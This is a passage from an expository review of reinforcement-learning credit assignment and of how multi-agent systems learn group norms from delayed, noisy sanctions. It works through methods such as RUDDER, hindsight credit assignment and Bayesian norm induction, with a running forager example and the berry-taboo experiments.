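To approximate this, RUDDER trains a neural network on completed episodes to predict the total return from what has happened so far. The reward for each step is then the change in that prediction since the previous step. The episode's total reward stays the same, so the best policy does too, but the agent no longer has to predict delayed rewards. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER learned significantly faster than whole-episode methods and exponentially faster than TD with traces.

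Suppose the forager eats a purple berry on half of its days, and each time a sanction of five points follows. At the start of a day the predicted penalty is −2.5. It drops to −5 when the forager eats the purple berry, so the berry receives −2.5. The blue berry two steps later does not change the prediction, so it receives nothing. The step at which the loss arrives also receives nothing. The other −2.5 goes to the start of the day, where it affects no choice.

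The result is less satisfactory if the sanction depends on meeting someone. Suppose the forager walks past another agent on half of its days, whatever it has eaten, and is sanctioned for eating a purple berry only on those days. The prediction is now −1.25 at the start of the day, −2.5 after the purple berry and −5 after the forager passes the other agent. RUDDER therefore assigns −1.25 to the berry and −2.5 to the walk past the agent. It has correctly identified what made the loss likely, but it assigns twice as much blame to the walk as to the violation. To assign all of the blame to the berry, the learner would have to know what the other agent disapproved of.

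The network learns only from completed episodes, so it can't learn from a sanction that arrives after the episode has ended, like the diner's review several days after the meal. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that later states can "explain away" the actions that caused a reward. If purple juice on the forager's hands is enough to predict the sanction, the network may rely on the stain and give the berry no credit. The same lasting sign that helps one-step TD can mislead this method, although requiring a prediction at every step reduces the danger.

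### Working backwards from the outcome

A value estimate answers the question of what will follow from an action. Hindsight credit assignment, the method of Harutyunyan and colleagues, starts from an outcome and asks how relevant an earlier action was to it. The agent learns a hindsight distribution h(a | x, y), the probability that it took action a in state x given that it later reached state y. Dividing this by the policy's ordinary probability of the action, π(a | x), gives a weight for each later reward:

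Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + E[Σₖ γᵏ (hₖ(a | x, Xₖ) / π(a | x)) Rₖ]

Here r(x, a) is the immediate reward, Xₖ and Rₖ are the state and reward k steps later, the sum runs over k ≥ 1, and E is the average over episodes. A weight of 1 means the action made no difference to reaching the later state, and a weight above 1 means it made that state more likely.

For example, suppose the forager picks purple on half of its visits to a bush, and a delayed loss of five points follows 40% of purple berries and 10% of blue ones. Purple berries precede 80% of the losses, so the weight is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, for purple and 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, for blue. Without discounting, each loss counts as 8 points against purple and 2 against blue. Since a loss follows a quarter of all visits, the averages per visit are 2 points and 0.5 points, which are the true expected losses. The length of the delay does not affect the weights,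 and every loss updates the estimates for both berries, including the one the forager did not eat.

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, identified a flaw in this method. A detailed state often reveals everything that the agent did on the way to it. If the forager's position and stained hands at step 14 show exactly which actions it took, the hindsight probability of each of those actions is 1. All of them then appear to have contributed to the loss, and the method becomes as noisy as a basic whole-episode method. Their alternative, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), asks whether the agent would still have received the reward if it had acted differently. It replaces the later state with a rewarding outcome u, and measures the contribution of an action as:

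w(s, a, u) = p(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

In one test of COCOA, an agent had to pick up a key long before reaching the door it opened. COCOA kept performing well as the distance between key and door grew, while the original hindsight method and the other baselines got worse.

The designer has to decide what counts as the same outcome. Meulemans and colleagues prove for a simplified case that defining outcomes by reward size alone gives the lowest variance. They add that when different objects give the same reward, the agent needs to represent the object that gave it. This applies to a sanction and a robbery that each take away five points. Suppose that the 40% of purple berries followed by a loss are made up of 30% followed by a sanction and 10% followed by a rival's attack, and that all losses after blue berries come from attacks.

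| Outcome | w for purple | w for blue |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss of five points | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Sanction | 1 | −1 |
| Attack by a rival | 0 | 0 |

When the forager distinguishes the two causes, the calculation attributes sanctions entirely to purple berries and attacks to neither berry. The method does not supply this distinction, so the learner must already be able to recognise a sanction.

### What became of these methods

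None of the three has replaced learning by closeness in time. Ramesh and colleagues observe in 2026 that many widely used algorithms still base credit assignment on returns weighted by λ. Researchers have also simplified RUDDER. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one successor that goes back to giving every step an equal share of the return, and another that fits the return from random subsets of the steps.

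The main weakness of the hindsight methods is that the probabilities they learn depend on the agent's own policy, which keeps changing. Schubert found that hindsight credit assignment with perfect probabilities clearly outperformed a standard baseline on every task, but that learned probabilities were hard to keep accurate as the policy changed. Extra experience gathered under a different policy could even make them worse. In a group, the probabilities also depend on the other agents' policies, which change as those agents learn.

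Ramesh and colleagues found another problem in COCOA: it treats immediate rewards in the old way, so random immediate rewards make it very noisy even when its hindsight is perfect. They corrected this and tested the new version in a game where a paddle must catch a falling fruit. They varied the delay between the last useful move and the result by freezing the paddle after a set number of steps. With large random rewards and a paddle that froze after four steps, the corrected method did well and a standard TD-based method failed almost entirely. With small random rewards, the TD-based method was best at nearly every delay. It was also far better at landing a simulated spacecraft, where useful feedback comes quickly. The case for hindsight is therefore strongest when a late sanction follows a long stretch of unrelated gains and losses.

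Li, Lee and Bareinboim compared ten earlier methods with their own, which estimates what would have happened if some of the agent's actions had been different while chance events stayed the same. In one task, the agent had to make every choice in a chain correctly and resist smaller immediate rewards. Every earlier method failed by the time the chain was 15 steps long, even though each run began with a successful example in memory. In a 100-step task without noise, several earlier methods matched or beat the new one, but all of them did worse when the researchers added noise. The tasks were small and artificial, and the researchers were evaluating their own method. On the chain task, it needed fewer episodes but not less total simulation.

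In the same paper, Li, Lee and Bareinboim calculated the credit for 13 steps in which an agent fetched a key, opened a door and reached a goal. When they compared the agent with one that behaved randomly, nearly every step received similar credit. When they compared it with one that walked straight towards the goal and ignored walls, the credit went to fetching the key and opening the door. Credit therefore depends on the behaviour the agent is compared with. If the forager could compare its day with that of a neighbour who obeys the taboo, the purple berry would stand out, but it would first have to know which neighbours obey.

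### Penalties that arrive summed and unlabelled

A plain reinforcement learner may receive several late penalties at once, as a single number. Theorists have studied this problem in multi-armed bandits, a simple model of learning from reward in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of K acts and its choices never change the situation it faces. Under *delayed, aggregated anonymous feedback*, the agent sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive at each step, and not which acts produced them. Its regret is how much less it earns than it would have by always choosing the best act.

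If no delay exceeds d steps, the agent can simply repeat each act d + 1 times and look only at the last step, when any sanction that arrives must come from the current act. This gives it T/(d + 1) clean readings in T steps. Good bandit algorithms have a regret of the order of √(KN) over N choices among K acts, and each choice now lasts d + 1 steps. The regret is therefore of the order of (d + 1)√(KT/(d + 1)), which equals √((d + 1)KT). With delays of up to 99 steps, this is ten times as large as with no delay.

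Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, showed that an agent can do much better if it knows the expected delay, or a bound on it. The regret then has the form:

regret with delay = regret without delay + a term that depends on the expected delay

Earlier researchers had found the same form for agents that see which act each reward came from. When the delays are bounded, the algorithm of Pike-Burke and colleagues exactly matches the worst-case regret of that easier problem. When they are unbounded, it does so up to logarithmic factors or an extra term for the variance of the delay. In this setting, not knowing which act each reward came from adds almost no regret beyond what the delay itself causes.

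The result depends on each act having a fixed average reward. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2021) deals with the harder case in which rewards follow no fixed probabilities and the consequences of one act can be spread over time, as when several neighbours object at different times. Neither model has changing states, so neither covers a norm that depends on the situation. Repeating one act gives clean readings, but with a maximum delay of 99 steps, a forager would have to eat 100 purple berries in a row to get a single reading.

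### Finding the forbidden act by elimination

An agent that cannot repeat one act at a time can still compare different periods. Suppose that it has 24 possible acts, of which one is forbidden, and that each penalty refers to something it did in the preceding period. The forbidden act occurs in every punished period. Each of the 23 harmless acts occurs in half of them, independently of the others. Any act that is missing from a punished period must be innocent, so the expected number of harmless acts still under suspicion after n penalties is:

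23 × (1/2)ⁿ

On average, about 0.7 harmless acts remain after 5 penalties and about 0.02 after 10. Five penalties are often not enough, since the chance that at least one harmless act remains is still 52%. The expected number first falls below 0.05 after nine penalties.

Doubling the number of harmless acts adds only one penalty to the total the agent needs. That total depends mainly on how often each harmless act is absent from the punished periods. If every harmless act occurs in 90% of those periods, the agent needs 59 penalties to reach the same level.

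Delay makes learning harder mainly by increasing the number of steps a sanction could refer to. Suppose the agent does each harmless act with probability 0.05 at any step. If a sanction could refer to any of the last 14 steps, each harmless act occurs in about half of the 14-step periods before sanctions. If it could refer to any of the last 100, each harmless act occurs in 99.4% of the periods, and the agent needs more than 1,000 sanctions to tell which act was punished.

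Strict elimination also assumes that every penalty is a correct sanction. If the agent suffers an ordinary loss in a period when it did not do the forbidden act, it permanently rules out that act. A safer procedure keeps a probability for each act and lowers it gradually, but this takes longer. Unpunished periods can help if the group punishes every violation, because the agent can then rule out every act it did in those periods. They help much less when enforcement is occasional.

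No procedure of this kind can separate two acts that always occur together. Suppose that whenever the forager eats a purple berry it drinks from the stream beside the bush, and that it never drinks there otherwise. Call the berry A and the drink B. Every period contains both or neither, so the record of penalties is equally probable whichever of the two the group forbids. By Bayes' rule:

P(A forbidden | record) / P(B forbidden | record) = P(A forbidden) / P(B forbidden)

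Whether it receives 10 penalties or 10,000, the forager ends with the same relative suspicion of the berry and the drink that it started with. Learning algorithms still assign blame, but the split depends on the algorithm. Eligibility traces put more blame on the drink because it comes later. RUDDER puts all of it on the berry because its prediction has already fallen by the time the forager drinks. Hindsight methods also blame only the berry, since the drink is certain to follow and the sanction adds no information about it. Equal credit divides the blame in half. To find out which split is right, the forager has to do one act without the other, or see another agent do so.

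## Experiments in which a taboo replaces a delayed harm

A late sanction is hard to trace, but it can still arrive sooner than the harm the norm guards against. People who eat maize without soaking it in an alkaline solution can suffer long-term health damage. Many cultures that depend on maize always soak it, often without knowing why. A cook who skips this step might fall ill much later, but a neighbour can object the same day. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* and simulate the same situation. Their agents had to learn to avoid a slow-acting poisonous berry, and only some groups had a taboo to help them.

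### The berry game

Twelve agents learned together, each with its own neural network, and eight of them played in each episode of 1,000 steps. They gathered berries of 24 colours, which grew back so quickly that there was little competition for food. Every berry was worth four points, but pink berries were poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate one, each berry it ate was worth only one point. Poisonous berries differed from the others only in colour, and no agent could see who was poisoned.

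Agents could zap one another with a beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three sets of rules. With no rules, zapping only lost points. Under the "important rule", pink berries were taboo. If an agent ate one, the others saw it marked by a change of colour until one of them zapped it. The agent that zapped it received the 35 points the target lost, for a net gain of 15. In the third condition, a harmless teal berry was also taboo, with the same marking and scoring.

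The ban on teal berries is a "silly rule", the term Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) use in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* for rules with no discernible direct effect on welfare. They argue that such rules make a system of norms more robust and easier to read. Other researchers have since used silly rules to test learning, because a learner cannot already know an invented rule. *Reading the Room*, for example, uses norms such as saying "brimble" instead of "because".

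The payoffs reward accurate enforcement. An agent gains 15 points for zapping a marked target and loses 20 for zapping an unmarked one, so it comes out ahead only if more than 57% of its targets are marked. Every zap lowers the group's total score, by 20 points if the sanction is correct and by 55 if it is mistaken. A prompt sanction of 35 points is enough to deter an agent from eating a four-point taboo berry if the chance of receiving it is above about 11%.

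### Enforcement before compliance

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall during training. In both conditions with a taboo, agents quickly came to spend less time poisoned than those without rules. After the initial learning period, the groups with a taboo also earned more in total than the groups without rules, even though punishment reduced their earnings.

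Köster and colleagues found that the populations learned their skills in a definite order. Agents first stopped zapping unmarked agents, which reduced the reward of both agents. They then got better at catching marked ones, and the number of correct sanctions rose sharply. Agents could learn to comply only after their neighbours had learned to enforce the taboo, so they began to eat fewer taboo berries after that. Sanctions then became less frequent because there were fewer violators to punish.

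The silly rule sped up this process. An agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden colour of berry separately, but chasing and zapping a violator is the same skill whatever the violator ate. With two forbidden colours instead of one, there were more violators to practise on. Inaccurate enforcers also lose fewer points when more agents are marked. An agent that hits others at random loses an average of 13 points per hit if a fifth of the agents are marked, but only 6 if two fifths are.

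Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, even though twice as many colours were forbidden. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the groups' total earnings in each. Groups with two taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for ten comparisons.

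The gain did not last. In an earlier manuscript on the same experiment, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) suggest two reasons. Maintaining a rule with no material benefit still reduces the agents' reward. The agents may also have avoided poison imprecisely, for example by moving more slowly in general. That would be a failure of attribution, since an agent that slows down eats fewer harmless berries as well as fewer forbidden ones.

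The published accounts of the experiment differ in some findings. In 2020 the same researchers reported that agents under the single rule later relapsed into zapping unmarked neighbours, but agents under two rules did not. The 2022 article does not report this relapse, so its case for the silly rule is based on faster learning and better avoidance of poison. The 2021 manuscript and the 2022 article give the same test statistics for the gain in earnings, but the manuscript places the gain in the third to fifth periods.

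Köster and colleagues also tested whether early practice at punishing explained later compliance. Among the 15 populations with the important rule alone, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. With both rules, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The 2021 manuscript had reported −0.5 for this condition. Even the single-rule correlation does not establish that punishment caused the improvement, because the agents in a population influence one another.

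### Which berry the agents blamed

Köster and colleagues tested what individual agents had learned by copying them at 20 points in training. They put each copy in a room with only one berry or one marked agent, and counted the steps until the copy ate the berry or zapped the agent, up to a limit of 30. The copies did not learn during these tests.

Agents trained with a taboo learned to avoid the pink berry, while those trained without one did not. Agents trained with the silly rule as well also learned to avoid the teal berry. They avoided pink berries more than agents with only one taboo did, and they punished the marked agent more. As in the full game, early punishing was associated with later avoidance of the poisonous berry, strongly under the single rule (−0.86) and less clearly under both rules (−0.46).

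These tests are good evidence that the agents correctly attributed the sanction to eating the berry. No other agent was in the room with the berry, so the agents must have been responding to the berry itself. An agent that lost 35 points could instead have learned to run away from other agents and kept eating pink berries, as the forager does when it mistakes a sanction for a robbery.

The agents also complied when nobody could punish them, but reward alone could explain this. Eating a taboo berry in private offered no protection during training, because the mark remained until someone zapped the offender. The agents therefore had little reason to learn a separate policy for when they were alone.

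The agents learned all this without seeing their own marks. According to the 2021 manuscript, a visible mark "would trivially solve the credit assignment problem". Even one-step TD could use such a lasting sign of the violation to pass the penalty back to the berry. Without it, the agent had to rely on memory, which its network's recurrent layer provided. The 2022 article gives a different reason for hiding the mark, that whether something violates a norm depends on the observer.

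The sanction was also late, because another agent first had to notice the violator, get close enough and aim the beam. The world was 33 cells by 12, and each agent saw a 15-by-15 square of cells around itself. If the agents were evenly spread, only about two of the other seven would have had the violator in view at any moment. Those two might not have chased it, since chasing takes time that an agent could spend eating.

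This delay shrank as the agents became better at catching violators. Köster and colleagues point out that, when enforcement is poor, many violations go unpunished and others are punished only after a long delay. One agent's skill at enforcement therefore made sanctions more certain and more prompt, which made credit assignment easier for the others.

Some ambiguity remained even when enforcement was good. An agent already marked could apparently eat more taboo berries without further penalty until someone zapped it. Under two taboos, a single loss of 35 points could therefore be for a pink berry, a teal one or several of both. The agents still learned to avoid both colours. Since there were 24 colours, they must often have eaten one taboo berry without the other, which gave them the varied experience required to identify the punished colours by elimination.

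The agents in this game also did not have to tell sanctions from ordinary losses. Food was plentiful, so they had no reason to attack one another over it. Only the beam could take 35 points from an agent at once, so every such loss was a sanction, whether correct or mistaken. The agents' success does not show that they could have learned the taboo if others had also attacked them to steal food or to compete for it.

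### Why the agents never traced the poison

Köster and colleagues attribute the failure without rules to interference. By the time the poison took effect, an agent had eaten many other berries and perhaps met many other agents, any of which could appear to be the cause.

The poison still did enough harm to be worth avoiding. Suppose an agent eats one berry every ten steps. Once the poison takes effect, the agent loses three points per berry, or 0.3 points per step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Köster and colleagues used, the total discounted loss is about 11 points when the agent eats the pink berry, provided that most of the episode is still to come. The berry itself brings only four points. In this simple calculation, the agent benefits from avoiding the first pink berry as long as it eats more than one berry every 27 steps.

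The sanction is a much clearer signal than the poison. If it comes ten steps after the violation, its discounted value at the time of eating is a loss of about 32 points, and the agent takes the whole penalty in one step. The poison's damage is spread over hundreds of steps, and the only sign of it is that each berry brings one point instead of four. Eating another pink berry does no further harm to a poisoned agent, so an episode contains at most one drop in income to learn from, while the same agent could be zapped many times.

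The taboo therefore replaced the delayed harm with a penalty that was earlier, larger and more concentrated. Comparing the three conditions does not separate these changes, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the shorter delay.

The training procedure may also have contributed to the failure, though this is an inference from the published settings and Köster and colleagues do not discuss it. Their networks learned from sequences of 100 steps, and the poison took 100 steps to act. Even if an agent ate a pink berry at the first step of a sequence, the poison could not take effect until step 101, after the sequence had ended, so no sequence could contain both the eating of a pink berry and the harm it caused.

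A sanction would often fit into the same sequence as the violation. If the agent is equally likely to eat the berry at any step of a sequence, the proportion of cases in which a penalty falls within it depends on the delay as follows:

| Delay in steps | Berry and penalty in the same sequence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 90 | 10% |
| 100 | 0% |

The poison's effect could still have counted indirectly against eating the berry. The networks used the training method of *IMPALA* (2018), which learns value estimates alongside the policy. The estimate at the end of a sequence stands in for the rewards that come later. If a network's memory still held a record of the pink berry when the next sequence began, the network could learn to predict lower rewards, and the lower estimate could then count against eating the berry. But the network would have to keep this record from one sequence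 to the next before it had learned that the record was useful.

The result without rules is therefore weaker evidence about delay than it first appears. It shows that this learner, trained on sequences of this length, did not connect eating the berry with a harm that began 100 steps later. A learner trained on whole episodes, or one that used a method such as RUDDER to move the penalty back to the step when it ate the berry, might have done so.

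The agents that complied had learned that eating pink berries led to being zapped, but they had not traced the poisoning to the berries either. Those with two taboos had also learned that eating the harmless teal berries led to being zapped, so their experience gave them no way to tell which taboo protected them. This hardly mattered for the group while enforcement continued, because avoiding pink berries kept an agent healthy whatever its reason.

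### What the designers supplied

The environment determined which berries were taboo, marked every violator without error and rewarded agents for zapping violators. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show how norms emerge or why anyone would be rewarded for enforcing them. They also note that a population of 12 is too small to represent a human society accurately. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had a harder task in one respect, because they had to learn for themselves what the group disapproved of.

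A taboo on a colour of berry is also comparatively easy to discover, because the violation is a single act involving a visible object that looks the same in every episode. Norms about queues or procedures can depend on a sequence of actions and on what others are doing.

The deep Q-networks in NormGym learned much less from a penalty that did not depend on other agents catching them. Li and colleagues added penalties of 20 points for a violation and five for a collision. On familiar layouts, the simpler network then achieved its goal without a violation in only 8.0% of episodes, up from 6.7%. A network designed to process images improved from 8.7% to 12.7%.

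The improvement looks much larger among completed episodes. The simpler network kept the norm in about 75% of them with penalties and about 7% without. But the penalties also made it complete far fewer episodes, so it may mainly have learned to do less. A prompt penalty is therefore not enough for a learner to identify the forbidden act, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive.

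### Unequal rewards as an early warning

In the berry game, the designers chose the taboo. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) instead gave agents an aversion to unequal rewards, which let them respond early to a delayed harm without being told which action was wrong. When one agent gains at the expense of the group's future, its rewards rise immediately, so inequality appears long before the harm.

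The experiments used two games, each with five agents. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and an area that the agents strip completely never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In both games, selfish behaviour benefits an agent immediately but harms the group later. An agent could also fine another agent 50 points by giving up one point of its own.

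Rewards arrive at different times, so a comparison at a single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards gradually lose weight, much as eligibility traces fade:

eⱼᵗ = γλeⱼᵗ⁻¹ + rⱼᵗ

Here rⱼᵗ is the reward of agent j at step t, and eⱼᵗ is its running total. Agent i then learns from a subjective reward u, which is its own reward minus two penalties for inequality:

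uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N − 1)) Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all agents other than i. The weight α determines how much agent i dislikes having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The weight β determines how much it dislikes having more, which they compare to guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

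For example, suppose one agent in Harvest is taking too many apples and has a running total of 6, while the other four each have 2. With these weights, envy subtracts 5 points from each of the four at that step, while guilt subtracts only 0.2 from the greedy agent. The four therefore have a strong incentive to give up a point to impose a fine that removes the greedy agent's lead, even if they don't predict that the apples will run out.

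In Harvest, envy greatly improved cooperation, even when only one of the five agents had it. Guilt helped only a little. In Cleanup, guilt was effective but envy was not. In groups of five guilty agents, two ended up doing most of the cleaning. Hughes and colleagues explain that a fine can discourage an agent from overharvesting, but does not make cleaning more attractive. An agent that feels guilty about being ahead can reduce the inequality by cleaning, since this produces more apples for the others.

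In the most relevant test for credit assignment, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequality. The delay removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup. In Harvest, effective policing emerged only when envy coincided with the overharvesting. This test is more direct evidence that timing matters than the comparison between poison and taboo, because it changed the timing of a signal without replacing the signal with a different one.

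The agents may not have learned what their fines were for. Hughes and colleagues suggest that, in Harvest, an agent that avoids whoever is fining it may cooperate as a result. The forager that avoids its sanctioner instead of the purple berries makes the same mistake, but in Harvest the mistake can be useful, because an agent that moves away puts less pressure on the apples in the area it leaves.

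Fines protected the apples in Harvest, but they also took away a large part of the group's gains. Agents that felt guilt avoided this loss in Cleanup, but only if they made up most of the group, because selfish agents could easily exploit them.

Inequality is also an imperfect sign of wrongdoing. An agent may be ahead because it started near a dense patch of apples or is better at finding them. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) starts from inequity aversion and tries to correct how it treats fairness in games where the agents are in unequal positions. In such a game, an envious neighbour could fine an agent that had taken no more apples than the group could spare. The fined agent would then look for a forbidden act in its recent behaviour, although it was fined only for earning more than the others.

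## Several sanctioners and mistaken sanctions

An agent fined out of envy can learn something about its neighbour from the fine, but nothing about a norm. Other sanctioners act on poor information, copy someone else or want revenge. To work out which action a sanction punished, a learner therefore needs some idea of how the sanctioner decides when to punish. Bayes' rule shows how much the learner's conclusion depends on that idea.

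### How much one sanction proves

Suppose a group sanctions 30% of violations, and a mistaken sanction follows any act, forbidden or not, with probability 0.05. Call the two rates q and m. After a forbidden act, a sanction arrives with probability q + (1 − q)m, or 0.335. After a permitted act, it arrives with probability m. The odds that the act is forbidden therefore change as follows:

after a sanction: multiply by (q + (1 − q)m) / m = 0.335 / 0.05 = 6.7

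after no sanction: multiply by 1 − q = 0.7

If the forager knows that one of 24 colours of berry is taboo but has no idea which, the probability that purple is the taboo colour starts at about 4%. One sanction after eating a purple berry raises it to 23%, and a second raises it to 66%. But if the forager eats five more purple berries after the first sanction and nobody reacts, the probability falls to just under 5%, nearly cancelling the effect of that sanction.

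| q | m | One sanction multiplies the odds by | One silence multiplies them by | Silences that cancel one sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 10.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 16.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

When sanctions are often mistaken, each one is weaker evidence, though the absence of a sanction is as informative as before. If purple is taboo, the forager needs roughly 15 purple berries to become 95% sure of it at the rates in the first row, and roughly 41 at the rates in the second.

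The Markov game with sanctions records every silence as approval. How reliable that record is depends on q, which varies between groups. For *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to violations such as someone swearing at a day-care centre. On average, they chose to do nothing 73% of the time, to gossip about the offender or avoid them about 17% of the time, and to make a derogatory remark to the offender 10% of the time. An offender in such a group would notice few of the sanctions, so the third row of the table may describe its situation better than the first. The figures are only a rough guide, because participants were responding to imagined scenes and 293 of them were women.

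People elsewhere are more outspoken. Désilets and colleagues cite a survey in which people in 26 of 57 countries rated verbal confrontation as the more appropriate response. A newcomer from a quiet group who joins an outspoken one will underestimate how strongly silence there suggests that nobody objects.

### When several agents react

If two agents judge independently and both sanction the forager for the same berry, the odds rise by a factor of 6.7 × 6.7, or about 45. If the second agent always copies the first, the factor stays at 6.7. If it copies half the time and judges for itself otherwise, its sanction multiplies the odds by only another 1.27.

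Agents can also make the same mistake without copying each other if they rely on the same misleading trace. For example, two neighbours may both see blue juice on the forager's hands and take it for purple. The forager should therefore give more weight to sanctioners who saw the act from different places or who rarely meet.

Several sanctioners also help the forager tell a group norm from one agent's dislike. Suppose one neighbour sanctions it three times for eating yellow berries, while six others watch each time and do nothing. The three sanctions are equally likely whether the whole group objects to yellow berries or only that neighbour does, so they don't help distinguish the two. But each of the 18 silences multiplies the odds of a group norm by 0.7, and together they favour a private dislike by about 600 to 1.

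This calculation assumes that all six would have enforced a group norm independently. They might instead leave enforcement to one member, because punishing burdens the punisher but benefits everyone. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. If the group has a recognised enforcer, the others' silence is poor evidence that they approve.

### Learning norms from what others avoid

An agent can also learn what a group forbids by watching what its members avoid. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that learn this way. They define a norm as a rule that classifies an agent's history of states and actions as compliant or not. In their *norm-augmented Markov game*, every agent begins with beliefs about which norms the whole group follows, and it receives an internal penalty for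 breaking a norm it believes the group follows.

The hypotheses were 68 candidate norms. Some were prohibitions, such as a ban on moving onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. Others were obligations with a trigger, a required result and a time limit. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

To judge a candidate norm ν, the learner works out how other agents would act if they knew the norm and otherwise pursued their own rewards. It calculates the value Q of each action under that norm and assumes that agents usually, but not always, choose valuable actions:

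P(a | s, ν) = exp(Qᵥ(s, a)) / Σ exp(Qᵥ(s, b)), summed over all actions b

new belief in ν ∝ P(a | s, ν) × old belief in ν

For example, a neighbour stands between a purple and a blue berry of equal value. Without a taboo, it takes the blue one with probability 0.5. If a taboo lowers the value of purple by 2, it takes the blue one with probability 0.88, so seeing it choose blue multiplies the odds of a taboo by 1.76. Four such choices are stronger evidence than one sanction in the first row of the table, and in an obedient group they are much more common than sanctions.

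In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that earlier learners needed, but those learners started with much less. The newcomer had the list of candidate norms, a model of the environment and a full view of everyone's actions.

The newcomer also came to believe in many norms that did not exist. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the real norms with at least 95% confidence, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. When the group followed just one norm, that share was 6%. For example, the newcomer inferred that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% polluted, but the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. It also tended to conclude that a real obligation, to pay the cleaner, did not exist, because the farmer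 often failed to catch up with the cleaner.

Another cause was a shortcut. The number of possible sets of norms is enormous, so the agents updated each norm separately, as if it were the only one. This prevents *explaining away*, in which evidence for one cause makes another less likely. The same shortcut would distort learning from sanctions. Suppose the forager gives eating the purple berry and drinking from the stream each a 10% chance of being forbidden, and receives one sanction after doing both. It then receives three more after eating purple berries without drinking. If it considers the two hypotheses together, the probability that drinking is forbidden rises to 33% after the first sanction, then falls to 15% after the other three, because the berry now explains the first one. If it updates them separately, that probability rises to 43% and stays there.

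These agents learned only by watching others comply, since the experiments contained no sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that sanctions could be added to the framework, as both evidence of a norm and a motive to comply. A learner that already suspected a taboo from its neighbours' choices would then have fewer possible explanations for a sanction.

Assuming that everyone shares the same norms can also mislead learners. When three novices played together without any established norms, each treated the others' behaviour as evidence of norms that the others did not yet have. They converged on a common set of norms, many of which served no purpose.

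### Learning what a sanctioner wants

People seem to reason about sanctioners in a similar way. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues tested this with the ultimatum game in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024). One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing, so the receiver can punish an unfair proposer at their own expense.

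In each of two experiments, 200 participants accepted or rejected offers on behalf of a receiver called the Teacher. After every choice in the first experiment, they saw what the Teacher would have preferred. One Teacher usually rejected offers that gave it too little. Another also rejected offers that gave it too much, which few people do.

The researchers compared two main explanations of how participants learned. In the reward-learning models, a participant kept a separate value for accepting and rejecting each type of offer, and raised the value of a choice when it matched the Teacher's. In the preference-inference model, the participant used the feedback to estimate the Teacher's envy and guilt, the same two aversions that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents. The Teacher's value for receiving x out of 100 was:

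U(x) = x − α max(50 − x, 0) − β max(x − 50, 0)

Here α is envy, β is guilt, and the Teacher rejects any offer with a negative value. If the Teacher rejects 30, then 30 − 20α is below zero, so α must be greater than 1.5. Even with an α of 1.5, an offer of 10 is worth −50, so the participant can predict that the Teacher will reject that too. A learner with a separate value for each offer would have to see the Teacher reject 10 to learn this.

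Preference inference fitted the participants' choices best, but this is limited evidence for inference. A model with fixed levels of envy and guilt, which learned nothing, also fitted better than every reward-learning model, so part of the advantage came from describing preferences in terms of envy and guilt. The reward-learning models also could not generalise between offers, whereas a neural network trained on rewards might.

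The second experiment tested generalisation directly by withholding feedback on the most unequal offers. Participants whose Teacher disliked receiving too much still became more likely to reject an offer of 90 out of 100 on its behalf. Their own later choices moved in the same direction, but not statistically significantly (p = 0.06). Among offers that gave the Teacher too little, rejections of the most unequal one rose significantly with one Teacher but not with the other.

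The participants were learning whom to punish, and nobody punished them. Any feedback they received was immediate and showed the Teacher's preference directly, so they had no delayed or ambiguous sanctions to interpret. The study supports the idea that people model a punisher's standards, but not that they can infer those standards from penalties alone.

### Retaliation and rivalry

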